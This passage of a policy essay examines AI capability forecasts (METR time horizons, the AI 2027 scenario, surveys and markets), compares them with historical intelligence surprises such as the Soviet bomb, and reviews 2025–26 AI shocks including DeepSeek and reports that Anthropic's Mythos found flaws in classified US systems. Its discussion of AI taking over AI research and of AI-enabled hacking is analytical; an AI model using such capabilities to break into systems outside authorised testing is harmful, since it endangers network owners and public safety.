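The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, that would take 2.4 doublings. Even if they meant January 2030, each doubling would take about 18 months, so they were expecting progress to slow to less than half its long-run rate. Superforecasters, who badly underestimated AI in 2022, now expect faster progress than the AI experts do. They said 2028, which implies a doubling time of eight to thirteen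 months.

The current figure is hard to establish. Mythos Preview was still the newest entry on METR's public list in early September. In June, METR (2026) had tested its successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of the hardest software tasks available and could not find the upper limit of its abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that model substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. In its November update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

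Outside estimates of the 80 percent horizon vary widely. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, was on track. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on September 1. The two estimates are about two doublings apart, or more than eight months of progress at the recent pace. Forecasters therefore disagree about how capable AI is now, as well as how capable it will be in 2028.

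### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. One of its graphs shows the 80 percent horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes that August, and commenters in tdo's thread correctly pointed out how far behind the scenario it was. The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. The scenario also had AI scoring 85 percent by late summer 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was about 75 percent.

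Over a longer period the scenario looks better. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. Company revenue has grown faster than the scenario projected. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, and they thought events were more likely to move slower than the scenario than faster.

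Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had thought there were reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, with models reaching a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about a quarter of that. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but had not jumped.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, makes few predictions for dates that have already passed. He noted that OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months and calculated that, if this continued, annualized revenue would reach $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI reached that rate in June 2025, a few months late. He also expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have done so in mathematics and programming, but whether they have in work that requires judgment is less clear.

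In November 2026, METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled led several forecasters to move their dates sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who include the main writers of *AI 2027*, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 percent. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's whole research staff before 2029. They all now think AI will probably become able to do this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

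The people whose scenario ran too fast in 2025 found by late 2026 that their revised model was too slow. Others revised their forecasts too. John Croxton of the military news site Defense One spoke to AI experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and the headline of his article, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), quotes one expert's admission. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

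The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks they are overreacting. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he makes two objections. One is that much of the extra speed may come from the growing amount of computing power researchers have for experiments. The other is that METR's report covers the automation of AI research, but not whether automated researchers could then produce AI that beats top experts at everything else. People who expect a long delay usually expect it at that second step, for instance because the data AI would need to learn other kinds of work is hard to collect, so METR's report should not change their minds about the delay.

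Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their calculations might contain errors. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one company's report was never very firm, which is also a reason to be careful with the new dates.

### Surveys, markets and models

Forecasts of AGI take longer to check than forecasts of benchmark scores. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found all the main methods of forecasting AGI immature, mainly because almost no long-range forecasts have come due yet. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

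Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but knowing how current models work has not given them a record of predicting future ones. Repeated surveys show how opinion changes, which can happen very fast. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question, and some evidence suggests that experts tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

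Prediction markets and forecasting sites react to news within days, and their short-term forecasts are well calibrated. On the site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But these sites need a definition of AGI that someone can check. Such definitions are usually easier to meet, which probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys. On markets that use money, few traders want to tie up their savings until the 2040s, so a rich trader who wanted AGI to look imminent could move the price.

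Forecasting models based on computing power start from measurable quantities, such as chips and spending, and require the modeller to state every assumption. Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its median date was about 2050, which later analyses with newer data moved to about 2030. Small changes to the brain estimate can shift the date by decades. No independent group has systematically tested these models.

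Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that all these methods have moved towards earlier dates. But the methods mostly rely on the same evidence, so I would hesitate to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Survey respondents, traders and modellers all react to the same product launches and read the same METR charts. If those charts exaggerate what AI can do, all three groups will forecast dates that are too early.

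### Is this a fault of the security profession?

AI researchers with no connection to defence also underestimated the pace of AI progress, apparently by nearly thirty years in the case of mathematics. Critics blame security experts' low expectations on habits peculiar to their profession, which can't explain the researchers' mistake. The causes of error Todd identified in his own forecasts could affect any forecaster, and any forecaster could rely on an out-of-date measurement, as the panel did.

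In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less accurate about AI than domain experts, perhaps because forecasting politics had taught them to expect little change. Intelligence analysts could have learned the same habit. But there seems to be no public record of security experts' short-term AI forecasts to compare with the panel's, so nobody can say whether their forecasts are better or worse than superforecasters'.

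Practitioners in IST's survey expect AGI around 2032, while the panel's experts say 2050. AI experts have so often underestimated the pace of progress that the later date deserves less deference than the panel's expertise would suggest. The 2032 date could still be wrong, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, and experts who underestimate AI's mathematics scores can still be right about how long it will take AI to do the work of a good hospital administrator.

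It is reasonable to expect security analysts to forecast at least as well as someone who simply extends the trend on METR's chart. An analyst who extended the recent trend in April 2026 would have made a more accurate forecast than the median member of any group on the panel. An analyst who expects a departure from the trend may have good grounds, but should be able to explain them.

### From capability to security effects

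Even with a perfect forecast of the time horizon, a defence ministry would still have to estimate when AI will be widely used and what effects it will have. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is used in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Forecasters can also be wrong about capability and right about effects. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

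METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam compared his reconstructed figure of 26.7 hours with results OpenAI and Google have published for AI on their own internal work. The central estimate of AI's 80 percent horizon was about 12 minutes on OpenAI's work and nine minutes on Google's, so Naam's figure was 133 and 177 times as long. Some of the gap may be misleading. Naam's critics replied that Anthropic might be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks had no solution, no model could reach 80 percent. But a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office or on a military staff.

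The success rate that matters also depends on what the AI is used for. An officer who relies on AI to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones needs it to be right nearly always, and METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. A criminal looking for a way into a company's network can let a model fail nine times if the tenth attempt works. But retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon, whereas five independent attempts with a 50 percent chance each would all fail only about 3 percent of the time. On that third of the tasks, a hundred attempts would probably have been no better than one.

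Whether the criminal gets in also depends on things capability forecasts don't cover, such as what the model costs, whether its developer blocks that kind of request, and whether the company has used a similar model to find and fix the flaw first. Two analysts could agree on the horizon for every month of 2027 and still disagree about whether hospitals will be easier to attack at the end of that year.

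## What do past strategic surprises show, and do they resemble AI?

People who think security experts are behind on AI often bring up Pearl Harbor and the first Soviet atomic bomb. The bomb is a much better comparison. American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was working on one, tried for three years to predict when it would be ready, and got the date badly wrong. Many of their estimates are now public, so anyone can check what evidence they had and how they used it.

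### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman a short forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

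The test came about ten months before the CIA forecast's earliest date and nearly four years before its most probable one, mid-1953. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, but the CIA forecast they cite doesn't support a figure that large. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, quotes Hillenkoetter telling a congressional committee that October that it was an "error of a few months" and saying, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 date.

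*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb through the agency's files. The forecasts got worse as the analysts worked on them.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
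| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Americans detected the Soviet atomic test on September 3, 1949, when special filters on a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of radioactivity. This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Scientists at a private laboratory and at Los Alamos examined the samples, the Navy tested rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, and British planes found more traces north of Scotland.

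On September 9, Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report on the radioactivity. According to Burr, its first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. On September 20, a panel of leading scientists reported to the Air Force on the evidence for a bomb. The same day, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr blames this on the analysts' limited contact with the agency's scientific intelligence work. Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23.

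### Why the estimates were late

The main reason was uranium. The United States had nearly all the world's known high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50 percent or more, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. The Americans and British had also taken control of foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. CIA analysts believed these shortages severely limited the Soviet programme. But they had calculated the limit from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

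The analysts did have indirect evidence. In December 1946, a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making large amounts of very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. By January, the factory was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year, and there was no other use for so much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a plant near Moscow where German scientists were producing uranium. The analysts calculated that the calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

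The analysts understood this evidence. In June 1947, they wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium-producing reactors. But they argued that the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, so the programme must be going badly. They trusted an old estimate of Soviet uranium reserves over fresh reports of what a factory was shipping to the Soviets. One CIA scientist of the time later blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were uncomfortable with information from spies.

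In 1948, the CIA concluded that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It therefore raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might have in 1955, but still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for their first bomb.

Some evidence never reached the analysts. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. A State Department official wrote in a note on the July 1949 estimate that there was definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet programme had told Stalin in 1946 that he was using graphite because it was quicker. After the test, analysts worked out in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) that at least one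 production reactor must have been running undetected for almost a year, since about October 1948.

The State Department official also explained that the forecasters had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe. The forecasters believed mid-1950 was already a cautious date.

Espionage explains part of the error. Burr says spying on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two. If the analysts had known this and taken two years off their mid-1953 estimate, they would still have been almost two years late. But they didn't believe the spying had helped at all, and they held that view until at least July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed the Soviets details of the bomb.

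Steury also faults the analysts for using America's own experience as a timetable. I think he is too hard on them, because that timetable was almost exactly right. The United States had its first small reactor running in December 1942 and tested a bomb two years and seven months later, in July 1945. In June 1947, the analysts supposed that the Soviets had just reached the small-reactor stage, added the same interval and got January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up six months earlier, in December 1946, and the bomb followed two years and eight months after that. The analysts' later forecasts were even further off because they expected shortages to slow the Soviets down.

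The simple extrapolation was partly lucky, since without the spies the Soviets would presumably have taken longer than the Americans had. But the analysts would have done better to keep it than to adjust it for a bottleneck they had overestimated.

They may also have given the bomb too little attention. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to Soviet atomic energy. Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. On the broader question of Soviet intentions, the same analysts consistently said that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury reports that later research has vindicated them.

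So the failure was mostly in judgment and partly in noticing. Officials prepared earlier than the forecasts gave them reason to. In September 1947, General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear activity. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted one to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". By the spring of 1949, planes were making regular detection flights, more than a year before the earliest date analysts thought there could be anything to find.

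### Signals, noise and Pearl Harbor

In late 1941, American officials expected war with Japan and were reading its coded diplomatic messages, but they thought Japan would strike in south-east Asia. So the failure at Pearl Harbor was mainly one of judgment. The Army commander in Hawaii received a war warning ten days before the attack, but he prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which left them more vulnerable to bombing.

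The best-known explanation is by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND who worked through the 39 volumes of congressional hearings on the attack, according to the History News Network. Her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor* separates "signals", the information that pointed to what happened, from "noise", the much larger amount that pointed elsewhere. Some signals got lost among reports that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, secrecy rules kept some from people who needed them, and no one at the centre ever had all the signals.

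The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers. Stereotypes can narrow expectations too. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* argues that an intelligence officer who rejects part of a stereotype can still absorb that part from the opinions of experts who haven't rejected it.

Wohlstetter's theory explains Pearl Harbor well but the Soviet bomb less well. The Bitterfeld calcium was a strong signal with fairly little noise around it. Analysts noticed it and interpreted it correctly, but then overruled that interpretation.

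American intelligence failed to notice India's preparations for its nuclear tests of May 1998. Indian engineers did much of their work at night and planned around when American satellites passed overhead. They had learned what to hide in 1995, when American diplomats used satellite images to press India to call off an earlier test. American analysts also misjudged India's new government, which had openly promised to reconsider nuclear weapons. They did not expect it to follow through so soon, and few of them were looking for signs of a test.

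The United States failed to act on warnings about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Soviet scientists had announced their plans publicly, and American intelligence had said that March that a launch was possible within the year. The White House received the intelligence warning but did little to speed up the American satellite or prepare the public for coming second. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock to Americans' belief that the Soviet Union was too backward to get there first.

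### Can better analysis prevent surprise?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen the troops massing but misjudged the build-up as an exercise, because it believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep into Israel.

The strategist Michael Handel used this war as his case study for a theory of surprise. He summed up his pessimism in five paradoxes, and held that studying past surprises could lessen the effects of the next one but could not be relied on to prevent it. A lecture published by CHDS, a centre for homeland security studies, treats his "risk paradox" as the key to the theory. An attack may look so reckless that the defender dismisses it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. If Handel is right, the weaker side has the most reason to attempt a surprise, and its attack is the one a sensible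 analyst will find hardest to believe.

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms made after one failure decay before the next. He put most of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies also create new problems. For example, if analysts always present the worst case, their readers learn to ignore them.

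The lessons of one failure can even contradict those of the next. Betts cites the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American officials went wrong partly because they relied on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. In the October war, people had largely made the opposite mistake, ignoring raw warning signs because the finished analysis said war was unlikely.

False alarms make later warnings harder to argue for. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. The chief of staff took the danger seriously in May, but no war came. After that, he found he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, even when he was right.

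Researchers are still looking for ways to prevent intelligence failures. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, attributes to Betts the two ideas that motivate this search: accurate signals exist somewhere in the system before every major failure, and failures will happen anyway. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise, because the necessary data is often missing and leaders can still misread or politicise what they have.

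Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, thinks the whole debate suffers from sorting warnings into successes and failures. She proposes rating them by degree on three dimensions:

- **Analytical:** whether the analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- **Process:** whether the warning reached the people who needed it.
- **Political:** whether those people were receptive and responded.

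Ikani finds that British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea each did well on some criteria and badly on others.

The record on the Soviet bomb is similarly mixed. Analysts correctly predicted that a bomb was coming and that it would use plutonium, but they were badly wrong about the date. Their regular estimates reached the president and Congress, but the analysts seem not to have heard about the radioactive dust. It is fair to call this an intelligence failure, though officials did prepare to detect a test that the analysts thought was years away.

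Ikani's scheme also adds communication as a separate category to the split between noticing, judging and acting. If an analyst reaches the right conclusion but nobody reads the report, the analyst has neither misjudged the danger nor refused to act on it.

### Alarms that proved false

Governments have also prepared for dangers that did not exist. After Sputnik, American intelligence feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In December 1957, analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 within a few years, and John F. Kennedy later campaigned for president on the "missile gap". By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their count to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead. The analysts had been roughly right about the Soviets' ability to build missiles but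 had wrongly assumed that they were building them as fast as they could.

In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. They had plausible reasons. As Langan Riekhof and Lin explain, Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had a record of deception and had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. But after the 2003 invasion, American forces found no such programmes. This false alarm helped justify a war, which makes it at least as serious as several famous surprises that analysts missed.

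The most relevant false alarm was about AI. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic, understand speech and translate between languages. Japanese companies had recently beaten American ones in cars and memory chips, so the plan seemed believable. In a popular 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate computing. American computer companies set up a joint research venture. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Strategic Computing, which spent about a billion dollars over a decade on projects including a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. Britain started its own programme.

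The Japanese researchers built working machines, but few people wanted them. Cheaper general-purpose computers were improving just as fast, and the ministry ended up giving the software away. The alarmed Americans had reported the project's aims accurately, but they wrongly treated an ambitious plan from a successful rival as evidence that the rival would carry it out. Some of the money they spent in response funded useful research on parallel computing.

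A defence official who remembers this will understandably be slower to believe the next prediction of a revolution in AI. But the evidence in 1983 consisted mainly of a plan and a budget. An official would find what today's frontier models can already do far less reassuring than what the new machines could do then.

These false alarms tended to follow surprises in which a rival proved more capable than expected. The missile gap scare came just after Sputnik. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than American intelligence believed, and analysts in 2002 did not want to underestimate it again. Even the surprise of the Soviet bomb was followed by an overestimate. Burr describes an October 1949 report in which the Air Force said the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, although they had only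 a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951.

### The trouble with lists of surprises

Once people know how something turned out, the outcome looks more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked everyone how likely the various endings had been. Those who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Wohlstetter had already seen the problem in her own subject, writing that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

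It is easy to read the story of the Bitterfeld calcium with hindsight bias. The calcium looks like decisive evidence now because historians pick it out of the files and set it beside the date of the Soviet test. But by July 1948, analysts had also learned that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the summer before, which suggested that a test was further off.

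A list of past surprises also has a selection problem. It can't show how often analysts miss dangers, because it leaves out the dangers they caught and the quiet years in which they correctly predicted that nothing would happen. Suppose an intelligence office considers 1,000 possible dangers, 50 of which happen, and it gives good warning of 40. A critic could write a powerful book about the ten it missed. The critic could write the same book if the office had missed those ten but caught only four others, or 400.

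Many intelligence successes can't be identified. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction looks wrong. Betts notes that such a success would discredit the analysts.

Counting correct forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. Betts repeats a story about a British official who retired in 1950 after 47 years in the Foreign Office. Every year, worried colleagues had come to him predicting war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." If he had put the chance of war at zero every year, his Brier score would have been about 0.04, better than that of the Canadian analysts who forecast so well in Mandel and Barnes's study. But his discrimination would have been zero, and the two years he got wrong were presumably 1914 and 1939.

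False alarms such as the missile gap, Iraq and the Fifth Generation do not show that most alarms are false, just as Pearl Harbor does not show that most dangers go unseen. These cases are useful for showing how analysts go wrong, but complete sets of forecasts, such as the one Mandel and Barnes scored, are much better evidence of how often they do.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Secrecy caused much of the surprise in the historical cases. Soviet weapons plants were deep inside a closed country, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. Frontier AI, by contrast, is mostly a commercial product. Anyone can pay to use the best public models, researchers publish many of their methods, and outsiders test each new release within days.

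Secret AI work happens largely inside American companies. This gives the American government a big advantage, because it can ask those companies for information, hire their staff or pass laws requiring disclosure. None of these methods would have worked against the Soviet Union under Stalin. Other governments have a smaller advantage because the companies are foreign to them.

Deception also matters less in tracking AI. Handel's theory concerns an enemy who chooses the time and place of an attack to surprise a defender. AI companies usually want investors and customers to know what their models can do, so much of the noise in AI is exaggeration. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that a fair number of the early scientific claims promoted as revolutionary by the media and institutions fail independent testing. AI analysts therefore have to guard against believing too much as well as too little, and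 can often settle the question by trying the product. Handel is a better guide to how an enemy might use AI in war, where concealment is still just as valuable.

AI progress is also harder to judge than a nuclear test, because no single event proves it. The Soviet explosion threw dust into the air that any country with a plane and a filter could collect. An AI developer can train a new model without leaving any trace that outsiders could detect, and after a release people argue about what the model can do, as they have over the time horizons of the latest models. AI could therefore overtake a government without any one event forcing its officials to admit it.

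### Which lessons carry over

Secrecy and deception matter less for AI, so the main remaining danger is misjudging its pace. The Soviet bomb is a close precedent for that mistake. American analysts knew what was coming and who was building it, and their own bomb project was a good example of how long it took. They still expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, mainly because they were too sure that the Soviets were short of uranium.

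Advanced chips could have the same role in forecasts about China that uranium had in forecasts about the Soviet bomb. They are an essential input, the United States restricts their export, and analysts can try to count them. The uranium shortage was real, as are the limits on China's chip supply, but those limits may be looser than analysts think. The modern equivalent of the Bitterfeld calcium would be a Chinese model that performed better than its developer's estimated chip supply should allow. An analyst repeating the mistake of 1947 would conclude that the model's test results must be misleading. It would be wiser to check the results and the chip estimate equally carefully.

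The CIA's forecasts also show how an estimate can become fixed. Once analysts had settled on mid-1953, they repeated it in report after report, and several agencies endorsed it. Their agreement added less support than it seemed to, because they were all endorsing one calculation based on one view of Soviet uranium. AI forecasts face the same risk wherever many people rely on METR's chart.

Planners at the time would have been better off paying more attention to the earliest date than to the most probable one. The earliest date, mid-1950, was wrong by months, and a government that had used it as a deadline would have been nearly ready. But the Fifth Generation shows that preparing for the earliest date also has drawbacks, so this approach works best for preparations that would be worth having even if the danger came late or never.

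The detection flights were such a preparation, and they did not depend on a correct forecast. They produced 111 false alarms before the real one. The false alarms did little harm because each led only to more tests, and Truman waited for several laboratories to agree before he said anything in public. If each alarm had sent bombers into the air, the system would have needed to produce far fewer false ones.

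Handel and others would add that a country should prepare to be surprised. Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, argues in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* that what happens after a surprise can be as challenging as the surprise itself. For AI, preparing could mean keeping ways to run a hospital or a power grid by hand while engineers repair software that an unexpectedly capable model has broken into. Such plans would be useful whether the model arrived in 2027 or 2035.

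## Did governments see the AI shocks of 2025 and 2026 coming?

Governments saw more coming than their critics allow, but they sometimes misjudged who would be involved, and some of their responses were late or confused. Four shocks are a reasonable test: the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models of December 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic's Mythos and the hacking fears of spring and summer 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face that July, and the cryptographic weaknesses that the American government announced on December 2. Historians can read the CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb, but the files on these cases remain classified. The evidence is press releases, news reports and what officials chose to disclose, so it shows much more about what the public could have known than about what analysts wrote.

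### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1, the first model of this kind, on several benchmarks, and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then a record for a single day.

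Investors were partly reacting to a figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier, when it reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. The figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total.

The models challenged many people in Washington who thought that frontier AI required enormous spending on chips and that Chinese developers could imitate American models but not innovate. The doubts about spending were brief, but DeepSeek weakened the second belief for longer.

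OpenAI had given the government a good forecast of when competitors would catch up. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials before releasing o1, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the team had estimated OpenAI's lead over its competitors at four to six months. DeepSeek caught up after five months. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be a Chinese lab.

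So an official who believed what OpenAI said would have known roughly when the lead would end, and could have spent those months asking who might end it. Some people already knew about DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had published several articles about its abilities. Chinese media had been profiling the company and its pursuit of AGI since 2023, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

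The Cipher Brief lists other, less convincing clues, which look like signals now because DeepSeek succeeded. One is that DeepSeek had taken a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, but plenty of start-ups rent offices. Another is that its home city, Hangzhou, was reimbursing AI developers for up to $34 million of computing power a year, so an analyst who followed Chinese AI policy would have known to watch companies there. But Hangzhou has many technology companies.

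Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief concludes that the intelligence agencies had probably done some initial research but had not warned anyone about the implications of DeepSeek's work. That is a reasonable guess, though leaders can also be surprised because they ignored a warning or never read it. Many leading American AI developers were surprised too, and a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. DeepSeek's existence and quality surprised mostly markets and politicians. A wider group was wrong about who would catch up first, including specialists at the company with the most reason to get it right.

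American limits on chip exports may have misled people in this case, as the Soviet uranium shortage had misled the CIA. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on security and economic relations with China, said with hindsight in May 2025 that people should have expected engineers with fewer chips to look for other methods. But his commission had not ignored Chinese AI, since its top recommendation to Congress in 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

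It is harder to judge whether Washington acted well afterwards. In July 2025, six months after R1, the White House published an AI Action Plan aimed at American dominance in the field. It is unclear how much of the plan was a response to DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief called for a more specific change, making it easier for intelligence analysts to talk to American companies. Agencies treated these conversations as a form of intelligence collection, and analysts had to get through considerable bureaucracy first. In 2024, an analyst curious about DeepSeek could read SemiAnalysis's published work more easily than she could call the people who wrote it.

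### Mythos and AI-enabled hacking

Public information was enough to expect AI to become good at hacking. Danzig had publicly warned of it in July 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave vetted organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The Next Web (2026) reported that in early evaluations Mythos found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and browsers. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

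Senior officials noticed quickly. On April 21, Kevin Warsh, the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators that the central bank should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop. The intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their own networks.

The public learned of those tests from Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd was not there to confirm or qualify it. The committee's notice for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research institutes.

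There is good reason to doubt the strongest reading of Warner's words. An unnamed American official confirmed in an Associated Press interview that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but added that it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment.

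The distinction matters a great deal for a classified network because an attacker must first reach the network, which is normally cut off from the public internet. The attacker must then find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and move from the first computer to one that holds something worth stealing. Testers working with the network's owners can skip the first step, and the unnamed official's account covers only finding a flaw.

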